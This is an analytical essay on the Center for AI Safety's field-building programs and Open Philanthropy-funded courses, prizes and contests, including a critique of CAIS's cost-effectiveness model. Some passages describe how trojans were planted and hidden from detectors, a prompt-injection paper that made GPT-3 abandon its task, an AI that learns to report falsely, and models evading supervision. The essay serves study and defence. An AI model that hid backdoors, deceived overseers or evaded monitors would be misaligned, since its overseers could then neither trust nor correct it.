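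Some participants could also meet in person at their universities. The free programming school freeCodeCamp republished the lectures as a single course, which Class Central's *AI Safety* lists in 22 parts. The school's audience is much broader than the EA Forum's, though it presumably includes few professors.

CAIS's figure of 300 students trained in technical AI safety presumably covers both programs. If so, about 200 to 240 of them took the shorter course, depending on whether CAIS counts people who dropped out of ML Safety Scholars.

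### A textbook for people outside machine learning

In 2024 CAIS began teaching people outside machine learning with a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024). It treats AI safety as a problem for society as well as for machine learning, and draws on engineering and economics. It explains deep learning and the difficulty of building safe models, then covers accidents, malicious use, international treaties and races between developers. The book is free to read online, and Taylor & Francis published the print edition in December 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) calls it the first comprehensive AI safety textbook that people outside machine learning can follow.

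The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) announced the book and an online course. *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024) describes the first run, which was free and lasted from July to October. Each week for nine weeks, participants read for two or three hours and joined a two-hour video discussion with a facilitator. They then spent four weeks on a project of their own and received a certificate. They needed no technical background.

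The course had 240 participants in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety, more than twice as many as ML Safety Scholars admitted. The course's terms do not mention a stipend. People with jobs or degrees to finish will apparently study five hours a week without pay, so donors probably need to fund stipends only for full-time study, or for students who would otherwise take a summer job.

Further groups took the course in 2025. That October, *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025) invited members of a political science association's mailing list to join the winter run. In this case CAIS approached academics directly rather than through EA channels, but they were political scientists.

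Some participants were technical, however. *Featured Projects* lists five best projects from the spring and summer of 2025. One tested a training method against adversarial attacks, another detected attackers hijacking groups of AI agents, and a third proposed a way to rate how much people should trust benchmarks. The other two were about protecting insiders' role in AI safety and about China's computing centers.

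By November 2026, the Center for AI Safety described the course on its website as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders". The number may include people who did not finish, and "leaders" is a prediction about participants' careers.

CAIS has also worked with Coursera, an online teaching platform, on a course, Introduction to AI Safety. According to Hendrycks, it is a free, abridged and updated version of the textbook, with three modules on what AI can do, its major risks and how to govern it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI Safety Newsletter*, announced a new introductory course in October 2026, presumably this one. Even a very large enrollment would be weak evidence of recruitment into ML safety, because none of the modules teaches how to do research.

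### Paying professors to write courses

Open Philanthropy paid academics to develop their own courses. It expected to give a mid-career academic about $30,000 to $50,000 for summer salary, release from other teaching, graduate assistants and similar costs. Applicants sent a one-page outline, a short reading list, a budget and a CV, which is far less work than a government proposal. Open Philanthropy hoped grantees would teach the course at least three times but did not require it.

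Funding professors to develop courses has a clear advantage over CAIS's programs as a way to reach the mainstream. Professors who apply probably care about the subject already, but their students may just need another course that fits their timetable. It can also be cheap. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* (2023) records a grant of $31,773 to support Daniel Brown in developing such a course. If he taught it three times, to 30 students each time, the grant would come to about $350 per student.

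However, few of the grants went to technical subjects. Coefficient Giving lists 17 past awards. Judging by the titles and descriptions, five of the courses are about AI, and only Brown's course and Mike X Cohen's course on mechanistic interpretability teach technical ML safety. Eight others are about effective altruism or longtermism, the view that the long-term consequences of our actions deserve significant attention.

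Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois got $58,141 for a course on computation and humanity's future that covers alignment, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development* (2022) lists $15,524 for Jared Moore's course on the philosophy of AI. With Brown's grant, that makes about $105,000 for three courses on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT* (2022) lists $110,000 for two courses on existential risk, on top of earlier support for the same courses.

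Grantees had to send Open Philanthropy their enrollment figures and student evaluations. The public list includes the courses and many of the syllabi but not the enrollments, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per student, though Coefficient Giving presumably could do so easily.

One grant was aimed at a professor's research instead of her students. Good Ventures lists $94,600 to Johns Hopkins University to release Anqi Liu from some of her teaching, so that she could explore and prepare for AI safety work, and to fund a retreat for her and her PhD students. Of these education grants, this one comes closest to paying a researcher to move into AI safety, and unlike a free course, it pays for the professor's time. The grant equals the cost of about 18 ML Safety Scholars graduates. That could be good value if Liu's group moved into safety, and comparing her publications before and after the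 grant would show whether it did.

The course-development program was still taking applications in September 2025 but had closed by March 2026, and Coefficient Giving does not expect to reopen it for the foreseeable future. Professors can still apply for course funding through a broader call for projects that help society prepare for advanced AI. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice to the university's researchers, says the call covers courses and has no fixed grant size.

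### Are universities teaching it?

Organizations other than the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) now offer free courses too. According to CAIS, Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals had already taught hundreds of people by 2022. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online courses on AI safety and governance, has published material that other teachers reuse. For example, *Intro to AI Safety Seminar (Spring 2026)*, an eight-week student seminar, adapts two of its courses. *Better Futures Fellowship* reports that its organizers have had 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 runs of various AI safety courses.

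Student groups can run such courses for almost nothing, but their courses require much less work. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week reading group that sets no work outside its weekly meetings. This makes it a good way for a busy student to discover an interest in the subject, though it would not teach them to implement a trojan detector.

There is less evidence that universities have adopted the nonprofits' material. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, has an open textbook and lists courses at the École normale supérieure in Paris and the University of British Columbia. It offers certificates for attending at least 80% of the sessions, but a nonprofit's certificate does not count toward a degree. CAIS invited professors to teach Introduction to ML Safety in 2022, and the in-person groups it offered at universities were sections of its own program.

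Harvard offered a graduate course on AI safety, *CS 2881R*, in the fall of 2025 (Barak, 2025). It required students to know the basics of machine learning and to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory. Students with this background could go on to work on almost any topic in machine learning, so a course of this kind is much closer to what CAIS wanted than a seminar that recruits through an AI safety group. But by 2025 professors had plenty of reasons to teach AI safety that had nothing to do with CAIS.

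## Workshop prizes and competitions, 2022 to 2023

While its first students took the safety course, CAIS also offered prizes to people who could already do research. In the autumn of 2022 the ML Safety Newsletter, a digest for researchers, listed $100,000 for workshop papers, $50,000 for detecting trojans, $250,000 for finding tasks at which larger language models do worse, $100,000 for models that recognize moral ambiguity and $625,000 for models that forecast world events. These add up to more than $1.1 million, and another contest on the list, about the future of AI, had a top prize of $1.5 million. At least two of the contests depended on money from the FTX Future Fund, which had also paid for ML Safety Scholars and which collapsed that November.

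### The NeurIPS workshop

Hendrycks organized the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 with Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song and two of his coauthors on the 2021 list of problems, Nicholas Carlini and Jacob Steinhardt. The seven-hour workshop took place online on 9 December and included six invited talks, two poster sessions and a panel. It covered the four areas of the 2021 list.

The organizers described the event differently to different audiences. The official page, NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, mentions "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but not extinction. To people in AI safety, the organizers presented the event as the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference, to their knowledge, to emphasize existential risk and discuss it explicitly. But academics who looked at the prizes would have noticed the subject, because $50,000 of the $100,000 was for papers that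 explained how their research related to catastrophic or existential risk. The rest was for the best papers.

The workshop attracted both mainstream researchers and people who already worked on safety. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, presented one poster on whether language models understand cause and effect and another on how people would like society to settle moral disagreements, which he offered as a possible target for aligning AI. Many other posters were about adversarial attacks and unusual inputs, which academics had published on for years. A few were only loosely related to safety, such as one on estimating treatment effects and another on classifying images when some categories have few examples.

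A donor should expect posters of this last kind from a workshop, because a researcher with a finished paper can show it to a new audience with little extra work. The presenters may have learned something from the other posters, but an accepted paper is poor evidence that anyone changed research direction.

### Paying authors to write about existential risk

To compete for the second $50,000, authors added an analysis of existential risk to their paper, normally as an appendix. They had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies for reducing it.

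Suppose a researcher had written a paper on detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. She could argue that the same detector might warn people when a powerful system meets a situation in which its goals lead it to behave badly. A good analysis would also discuss the obvious weakness, that a system capable of deceiving people might learn to look normal to the detector. To write this, she would need to read some of the literature on deception, which was presumably the purpose of the prize.

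The prize addressed Hendrycks and Woodside's worry that research would drift away from existential risk. It also came close to paying for relabelling, since an author could win without changing any experiments. The donor got some hours of a researcher's attention. That may be worth the money if a few authors then choose their next project differently, and CAIS later assumed in its cost-effectiveness model that such a small shift was plausible. The obvious check would be whether the winners' later papers have more to do with existential risk than those of authors who wrote an analysis and lost.

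### Two of the best papers

Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, all of Oxford's computer science department, won one of the best-paper awards, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Such a program may do damage that its reward doesn't account for, as when a cleaning robot breaks a vase. The researchers measured how much the program changed its surroundings and penalized it for those changes, while still letting it finish the task.

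This group was working on the subject before the award. Skalse had coauthored *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper well known in the alignment community on how a trained model could acquire goals its designers didn't intend. He and Abate had two more papers at the same workshop, one on inferring people's preferences from their behavior and one on whether a single reward can express every goal. Abate also coauthored a paper on cautious exploration in reinforcement learning.

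Griffin and Abate later worked on *Games for AI Control* (2024), which is about supervising models that might be trying to evade supervision. This is closer to concerns about existential risk than most of Abate's earlier work on verifying and controlling systems. However, Abate already had a doctoral student who cared about alignment, and that seems more likely to have influenced him than a share of $50,000.

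*Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro of the software company AE Studio, also won an award. It showed that a user could make GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, abandon the task its developer had set by typing a simple instruction. This award did go to people from outside the usual safety groups, but anyone who built products on GPT-3 had a commercial reason to study the problem. Perez and Ribeiro did the work before they won, so the prize could have caused the paper only if they wrote it with the workshop in mind.

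### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In July 2022 Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and others opened the Trojan Detection Challenge, an official NeurIPS 2022 competition. They wanted to know how hard it is to find trojans, or hidden behaviors, in a neural network when someone has tried to conceal them. On the competition's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), they call trojans the closest modern analogue of a treacherous turn by a deceptive AI.

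A trojan detector takes an entire neural network as input and outputs a score for how likely it is that somebody has tampered with the network. The organizers therefore had to create many networks. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes 8,000 of them, all small classifiers of handwritten digits, everyday photographs or traffic signs.

To plant a trojan, the organizers chose a trigger and a target label. The trigger was either a small patch of random pixels or a random pattern blended into the whole image. A trojaned digit classifier might label ordinary digits correctly but output an 8 whenever the patch appeared. They made the trojans hard to find by starting from a clean network and adjusting it, with a penalty for differing too much from other clean networks.

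Entrants in the main track received 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, labeled as such, but never saw the triggers. They used these networks to build a detector, then ran it on unlabeled networks, including 1,000 for the final ranking. The score was the probability that the detector would rate a randomly chosen trojaned network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

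Entrants in two related tracks received networks they knew were trojaned. In one track they had to name the target label, and in the other they had to mark where the trigger patch went. The organizers scored the marked area by dividing its overlap with the true patch by the total area the two covered.

In another track, entrants acted as attackers. Each team trained 200 trojaned digit-recognition networks whose triggers worked more than 97% of the time, and the organizers measured how well three existing detectors could identify them. In the final round, the organizers used one of the best attacks to make 1,000 more networks and challenged everyone to detect the trojans.

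| Track | First prize | Measure | Best result from existing methods | Winning result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojans | $10,000 | Chance of ranking a trojaned network above a clean one | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the target label | $5,000 | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | $5,000 | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Hide trojans | $5,000 | Success of existing detectors (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
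| Final round | $3,000 | As for detection | 60.3% | 100% |

Open Philanthropy paid for the $50,000 prize pool of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. The challenge's *Prizes* (2022) lists awards for the top three places in each track, totaling $45,500 across all tracks, and several small special awards. First-place teams could also coauthor the paper on the results and give a talk at NeurIPS. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries, 1,210 in total.

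The organizers tried to limit the advantage of having more hardware. They banned entrants in the detection and analysis tracks from training extra networks, and they inspected the winners' code. Student teams that could not otherwise take part could apply for $100 of cloud credits, and the organizers offered $500 to the best team that used them. At 2026 prices, $100 rents one A100 for about two days, which is little for research in general but may have been enough for networks this small.

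### How much the trojan results prove

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan that fools existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find. In the final round, the best existing detector scored 60.3%, but two teams ranked every trojaned network above every clean one. The winners of the main track, from the online trading company Exness, did this by computing a few summary statistics of the numbers in each layer of a network and feeding them to a basic statistical model.

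The competition greatly improved trojan detection scores, which is encouraging for a defender who receives labeled examples of the attack. But nobody has 500 labeled examples of advanced AIs that are secretly planning a treacherous turn. The detectors may also have learned to recognize traces of the organizers' method of planting trojans, rather than anything common to all hidden behavior. Locating the trigger, which requires more understanding of what the network does, remained hard. The competition didn't settle whether detecting planted trojans resembles detecting a treacherous turn.

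The scoring in the track for hiding trojans was also flawed. Entrants gained by pushing two of the existing detectors below 50%, but a detector that is wrong more often than chance becomes useful once somebody reverses its answers. Mazeika and colleagues still judged the winning attacks better than their own after allowing for this. CAIS wanted researchers to study this kind of problem, in which people can raise a score without achieving the goal behind it.

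Paying people to hide trojans might also help real attackers. The organizers answered that they had limited the track to toy networks, that research on attacks usually leads to better defenses, and that defenders should know if undetectable trojans are possible. These answers are reasonable for a network that reads digits, but they would be weaker for a competition on models that companies deploy.

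### Who took part

The results are less informative about recruitment. Some entrants had evidently worked on trojans already. The PurdueRutgers team, which came second in naming target labels and locating triggers, built on K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, two detectors that researchers at Purdue and Rutgers had published. The American government had also run TrojAI, a trojan detection competition, since 2019, so academics could win recognition for this work without CAIS. The new challenge added a deliberate effort to hide the trojans and a connection to deceptive AI.

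Exness is a more likely example of the contest bringing in new people, since trading companies don't normally publish on trojans. But its engineers already had jobs outside safety research, and winning a contest in their spare time is very different from making safety research a career. CAIS later assumed that engineers who entered would not change what they worked on afterward.

Mazeika ran the challenge again in 2023, with tracks for trojans and for red teaming, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for one of the trojan tracks, compared with 175 for the 2022 detection track, and a reward of $30,000 instead of $50,000. Interest was therefore about the same despite the smaller reward, although ChatGPT had made language models far more popular in the meantime. In *TDC 2023 Update*, Mazeika (2023)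 told entrants that the organizers were still evaluating the red teaming entries by hand a week after the competition closed. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred automatic scores because of this kind of delay.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

A team of researchers, most of them at New York University, ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered $250,000 to entrants who found tasks at which language models do worse as they get better at predicting text in general. Language models usually improve in a predictable way as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Tasks that reverse this trend might be early warnings of failures that would grow with the next generation of models.

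Each entrant submitted a set of test questions, which the organizers ran on models of several sizes. Anthropic, an AI company, supplied private models for the evaluation so that entrants could not tune their questions to them. Anonymous reviewers decided the prizes. Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and the other organizers ran the contest for the nonprofit Fund for Alignment Research, now FAR AI. The final round closed in October 2022.

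The organizers looked for entrants beyond the EA Forum. Their call on LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists, also welcomed philosophers and cognitive scientists and promised tools that newcomers to machine learning could use. This was sensible, because writing a good trick question depends more on knowledge of language and reasoning than on GPUs.

The rules allowed a grand prize of $100,000, second prizes of $20,000 and third prizes of $5,000. The judges awarded 11 third prizes and no grand or second prizes, which came to $55,000, or 22% of the $250,000 pool. A donor who had given the same amount in grants would have spent all of it, whether or not anyone found an important failure.

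McKenzie and colleagues published the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one of them, a prompt redefined a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π to 462, and asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, because they had a stronger memory of the usual meaning. In another, the prompt asked the model to end a famous quotation with a different word, and larger models tended to recite the original. McKenzie and colleagues traced the failures to four likely causes:

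- The model prefers text it has memorized to the instructions in front of it.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training data.
- The task contains an easier task that distracts the model from the real one.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

The paper also reports that some of the trends reversed in still larger models. This makes the tasks less valuable as warnings, but it also shows that a trend across small models can be a bad guide to what larger ones will do, which is useful for forecasting dangers. No entry was good enough for the larger prizes, but the contest produced a respectable paper and a set of tests that others could reuse.

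### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, had run a different kind of contest early in 2022. It was about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal calculations may reflect the theft, but if people reward answers that look right to them, the AI may learn to report that the diamond is safe.

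ARC asked for proposals for training the AI to report the theft. Entrants did not have to run experiments. Judges looked for a counterexample, a story consistent with what is known about machine learning in which the proposed training still produces a model that reports what people would believe. A proposal earned a prize if it got past the counterexamples ARC had already described or offered a promising new idea. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each. Another 24 received honorable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000.

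The Trojan Detection Challenge paid about $700 per submitting team, and ARC paid about $1,400 per proposal. ARC's entrants also needed only a few days and no hardware, so a clever mathematics or philosophy student who had never trained a network could enter. However, a trojan detector gets a score within minutes, while people can argue for years about whether an idea works. A machine-learning professor would also have found a NeurIPS competition easier to explain to a promotion committee than a written proposal on a problem her colleagues had never heard of.

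Hendrycks and Woodside wanted problems that many people could work on once someone had defined a metric. ARC was working on a problem for which nobody had a good metric, so a contest that rewarded only measurable progress would have excluded it.

### What happened to the FTX money

The Future Fund had provided the prize pool for the Inverse Scaling Prize. Its staff resigned at about the time FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, two weeks after entrants had finished their work. Open Philanthropy later gave FAR AI $49,500 for the contest, which is close to the cost of the 11 third prizes, so it probably replaced most of the lost prize money. The judges did not award the grand prize, which would have been much harder to fund.

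The Future Fund's own contest offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for writing that changed its assumptions about the future of AI, but FTX failed while entries were still open. After leaving the fund, Beckstead added a note in a personal capacity to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, telling entrants that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. One prospective entrant had already spent a couple of weeks on research and was planning another five. Open Philanthropy ran a replacement contest, which it hoped would encourage people who had started work for the Future Fund's contest to publish it. Six winners received a total of $225,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

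Open Philanthropy funded the Trojan Detection Challenge, which closed a week before the bankruptcy. ML Safety Scholars had ended in the summer, and the workshop went ahead in December. The ML Safety Newsletter had announced prizes for the forecasting and moral ambiguity competitions without naming a funder.

CAIS received more money from FTX than the budget of ML Safety Scholars would suggest. Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that FTX's bankruptcy managers wanted to question CAIS about $6.5 million it had received between May and September 2022. Bankruptcy managers can try to recover such payments for creditors, so a grant may not be safe to spend even after it arrives. Open Philanthropy made its first general grant to CAIS in the month FTX collapsed.

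A donor's failure hurts both grant recipients and prize entrants, but grant recipients usually have some of the money before they start. Prize entrants get nothing until the end, and they can't easily check whether the sponsor will still be solvent then. Having a university or bank hold the prize fund would remove this risk at little cost.

### Do prizes bring in new researchers?

Supporters of prizes like them because donors pay only for results. Most of the Inverse Scaling Prize's pool, for example, went unspent because no entry deserved it. The organizers still spent months designing tasks and judging entries, and losing entrants received no money for their time. The 70 teams that submitted to the Trojan Detection Challenge won an average of about $700, which would cover less than three days of an American PhD student's time at Hendrycks and Woodside's estimate of $100,000 a year. Most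 entrants must have had another reason to take part, such as curiosity, practice or something to put on a CV.

The publicity from these competitions matters more than the cash. A first-place team in the challenge got its name on a NeurIPS paper, and the organizers offered this even to teams in Russia, to whom they could not send money. People who don't enter can also learn from the announcement that hidden behavior in neural networks is an open problem and that there is a dataset for studying it, which they can use a year later without telling the organizers.

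Critics can reply that established researchers ignore contests. A professor with a salary and several grants has little reason to let her students spend three months on a problem that might earn them $10,000. She may let them enter a contest close to their existing work, but then the prize mostly pays for work already under way. This problem is greatest for best-paper awards, which go to finished work. The Oxford group's record fits this objection, but Exness's victory suggests that a new task attracts some newcomers, though they may not stay.

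Some people in effective altruism wanted much larger prizes, worth tens of millions of dollars, for solving major open problems in alignment. They pointed to the Millennium Prizes in mathematics, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous problems. Prizes that large might interest professors. However, mathematicians can check a proof, whereas ARC's contest showed that it is hard even to state what would count as a solution in alignment. Entrants would also risk losing more, since a group might spend years on a problem and come second.

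CAIS later estimated, using its own model, that the workshop was much better value per dollar than the challenge. This was largely because CAIS assumed that the workshop would attract more professors and the challenge more engineers, and it gave a professor's work far more weight. A comparison with PhD funding needs fewer assumptions. The $50,000 for the Trojan Detection Challenge would have paid a PhD student for about six months. Leaving aside the value of the entries, the challenge was the better purchase if the 70 teams that submitted something later did more than six months of extra safety research in total, or about two and a half days per team. CAIS continued to offer prizes, including for safety benchmarks in its 2024 SafeBench competition.

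## CAIS's 2023 estimate of what its programs achieved

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published cost-effectiveness models that estimated what its programs had achieved, along with their code and three explanatory posts. It had commissioned the models to help it choose between field-building programs. They covered the Trojan Detection Challenge, the NeurIPS workshop, a social event at NeurIPS, and several student programs, including ML Safety Scholars.

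CAIS estimated that the social event did about 170 times as much good per dollar as paying a scientist to do safety research, the workshop about 19 times as much, and the challenge a little over twice as much. These results depend heavily on CAIS's guesses about how many participants later changed what they worked on. CAIS called the analysis a starting point for discussion and said that its numbers were "not necessarily endorsed fully by CAIS".

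### What counts as a research year

CAIS counted benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time research, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness. CAIS's model converts all other research into this unit using seven factors.

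| Factor | What it measures | Values CAIS used |
|---|---|---|
| Research labor | Share of a full working year spent on research | 1 for a full-time year |
| Scientist-equivalence | Value of an hour compared with a research scientist's hour | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Research ability compared with the average in machine learning | 1 for professionals, about 0.9 for ML Safety Scholars |
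| Relevance | Value of the topic compared with adversarial robustness | Trojans 10, adversarial robustness 1, most other topics 0 or 0.1 |
| Productivity | Output compared with the researcher's peak | About 0.5 halfway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Value of later research compared with research today | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Chance of staying in AI | Probability that the person still works in AI | Declines over time |

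CAIS gave trojans a relevance weight of 10, meaning it would trade ten hours of work on adversarial robustness for one hour on trojans by the same person. CAIS multiplies the factors, so a professor who spends this year on trojans produces up to 100 QARYs, while an engineer who spends it on adversarial robustness produces 0.1.

For each participant, the model adds up the product of the factors over a 60-year career:

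QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence and ability are constants in the formula, so they come before the integral. The model does this calculation with and without the program, takes the difference as the benefit, and divides it by the cost in millions of dollars.

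The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the example of a program that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers who would otherwise work on topics with no relevance to safety. The program gives each of them a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. Each produces an expected 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, and together they produce 60, the same as if one of them switched topics for all 60 years. At a cost of $0.1 million, this is 600 QARYs per $1 million.

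The example leaves out the time discount. If research loses 20% of its value with every year of delay, 60 years of research would be worth about 4.5 QARYs instead of 60, and the program would produce about 45 QARYs per $1 million instead of 600.

### The results

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
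| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research scholarships | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Comparison: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Comparison: fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The biggest reason for the gap is the cost per person, which CAIS put at about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop, $300 for the challenge and $500,000 for the scientist. CAIS assumed that the scientist's research changes about 100 times as much as a participant's, but the scientist costs more than 1,600 times as much.

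Professors account for much of the difference among the three conference programs, because CAIS counted one professor as much as 100 engineers. Weighting people by their jobs cut its estimate for the challenge from 120 QARYs to 45, since so many entrants were engineers. It raised the estimate for the social from 180 to 400 and for the workshop from 340 to 710.

ML Safety Scholars did worse than either comparison. CAIS attributed this mostly to how little the course changed the relevance of students' later research. The students were also years away from doing any research, and the discount for that delay, together with smaller adjustments for productivity and leaving AI, cut their benefit about fiftyfold. The same adjustments cut the benefit of the conference programs about fourteenfold. CAIS estimated about 0.1 QARYs for each of the program's 63 graduates and about 0.5 for each guest at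 the social, where anyone who stayed more than five minutes counted as a guest. CAIS's estimate for a short conversation with a researcher is therefore about five times its estimate for a summer of paid study, which is a good reason to look closely at the assumptions.

How student programs rank against professional ones depends heavily on the discount rate. At 20% a year, one research year today is worth six research years in eight years' time, which is roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. The Center for AI Safety defended this rate by arguing that new research areas tend to grow exponentially, so people who join early have more influence and do work that nobody else would have done. It thought even 30% was plausible. But it also acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety research may need more advanced models than anyone yet has. If research gained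 20% in value with each year of delay, 0.23 research years in eight years' time would be worth one today. At very low discount rates, the undergraduate scholarships ranked above every other program.

### How fair is the comparison with funding researchers?

The scientist and the PhD student in the table are hypothetical. CAIS assumed that a donor could find people with ten times the average ability and move them from irrelevant topics to research on trojans, which it weighted tenfold. A year of such a scientist's work is worth 100 QARYs, which small adjustments for the discount and productivity reduce to 84. A PhD student gets the same factor of 100 but counts for a tenth as much as a scientist, is about half as productive, and does much of the work several years from now. This explanation comes from a reply to a commenter on CAIS's post who asked about the figures of 84 for the scientist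 and 8.7 for the PhD student.

The assumption of tenfold ability favors direct funding. With a scientist of average ability, the figure would fall from 170 per $1 million to 17. The assumed cost of a PhD student, $250,000 for five years, also favors it. A year earlier, Hendrycks and Woodside had estimated twice as much, $100,000 a year, which would lower the figure for a PhD student from 35 to about 17.

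On the other hand, the model assumes that a scientist funded to study trojans for a year returns to irrelevant work when the grant ends, while guests at the social may do slightly different research for the rest of their careers. This seems to undervalue grants, because someone who has spent a year building tools and publishing on a subject is surely more likely to stay with it than someone who heard about it at a social event. At the model's discount rate, direct funding would match the Trojan Detection Challenge if the scientist had roughly a one-in-three chance of staying on the topic. It still could not come close to CAIS's estimates for the social or the workshop.

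### The 2% that shifted

Nearly all of the estimated benefit of the conference programs comes from small, lasting changes in what participants study. For the challenge, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered had been spending half of their research on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. CAIS assumed that the challenge shifted 2% of their research toward trojans, and gave the new average as 5.15. It assumed that engineers did not shift.

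The 2% is ambiguous. If 2% of all this research had moved from 0.1 to 10, the average would have risen by 0.02 × 9.9, or about 0.2, to 5.25. A rise to 5.15 requires only one percentage point of all the research to move, taking the share on trojans from 50% to 51%. CAIS presumably meant 2% of the half that was not already on trojans. The notes to the post do not clarify this, but CAIS writes elsewhere in the post that the lasting effect of all three programs was around 0.05 to 0.1, which fits a rise to 5.15 but not to 5.25.

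Another CAIS calculation also supports this reading. It modeled a hypothetical prize for research on power aversion, which means making AI systems less inclined to seek power. CAIS gave the topic a relevance of 100, ten times that of trojans, and again assumed a 2% shift. It estimated that the prize would produce 490 QARYs, about 19 times as many as the challenge, with less prize money. Relevance explains a factor of ten. The remaining factor of about two makes sense if hardly anyone was working on power aversion beforehand, so that the 2% applied to everyone's research instead of half of it.

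The starting figure of 50% means that CAIS assumed in its model that half of the academic research by entrants to its best-known contest was already on the contest's subject. Under that assumption, the contest could redirect only the other half.

The benefit is proportional to the shift, so if the guessed shift is twice the true one, the estimated benefit is also twice what it should be. The table gives QARYs per $1 million.

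| Program | No lasting shift | Shift CAIS assumed | Twice that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 0 | 29,000 | 58,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | About 0 | 3,300 | About 6,500 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Only the work done during the contest | 390 | Up to 800 |

The challenge has some value even if it does not lastingly change entrants' research, since they worked on trojans during the contest. That work is probably a small part of the 26 QARYs, because the final adjustments cut the challenge's benefit about as much as the other programs', even though the discount hardly affects work done in the first few weeks. CAIS did not expect researchers to choose more relevant topics for the workshop papers themselves, so the workshop is worth almost nothing in this model unless it changes their later research.

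The workshop would still break even with funding a scientist if the shift were one-twentieth as large as CAIS assumed, but the challenge would fall behind if the shift were less than about two-fifths of the assumed size.

### How many people is that?

The model's figures imply about 200 entrants in the challenge. If half were engineers, a shift of one percentage point among the other 100 is equivalent to one person permanently switching from an irrelevant topic to trojans. The same total could also come from all 100 changing their research very slightly, and the model does not distinguish between these cases.

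In a thread under the Center for AI Safety's post, a commenter who had read the code for the social worked out that CAIS assumed it would raise guests' average relevance from 0.206 to 0.2574, or about 25%. That seemed a lot for one social. They put the gain at about 0.5 QARYs per guest and asked whether CAIS knew of a particularly valuable collaboration that had started there. They also noticed that the code seemed to divide the total gain among 400 guests, although its settings implied an average of about 312. If so, the mistake made the social look slightly worse than CAIS intended. CAIS does not appear to have replied.

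The commenter's figures suggest that the claim is smaller than it sounds. A rise of 0.05 among 312 people is equivalent to one or two of them moving permanently from a topic with a relevance of 0.1 to trojans. A gathering of 300 researchers could lead to that, but it could just as easily not, in which case the program rated best in the table would have achieved nothing. An event this cheap can be worth holding even if its chance of success is low, but concluding that socials are nine times better than workshops requires some evidence of what that chance is.

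Such a small effect is also very hard to measure. CAIS acknowledged that asking people for their impressions was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommended tracking participants' research before and after a program and comparing it with a control group's. This is the right kind of study, but it could not detect the shift CAIS assumed. A simple comparison would need around 40,000 people in each group to reliably tell a 51% share from a 50% share. Comparing the same people over time would reduce this number, though probably not to the few hundred who attend a workshop.

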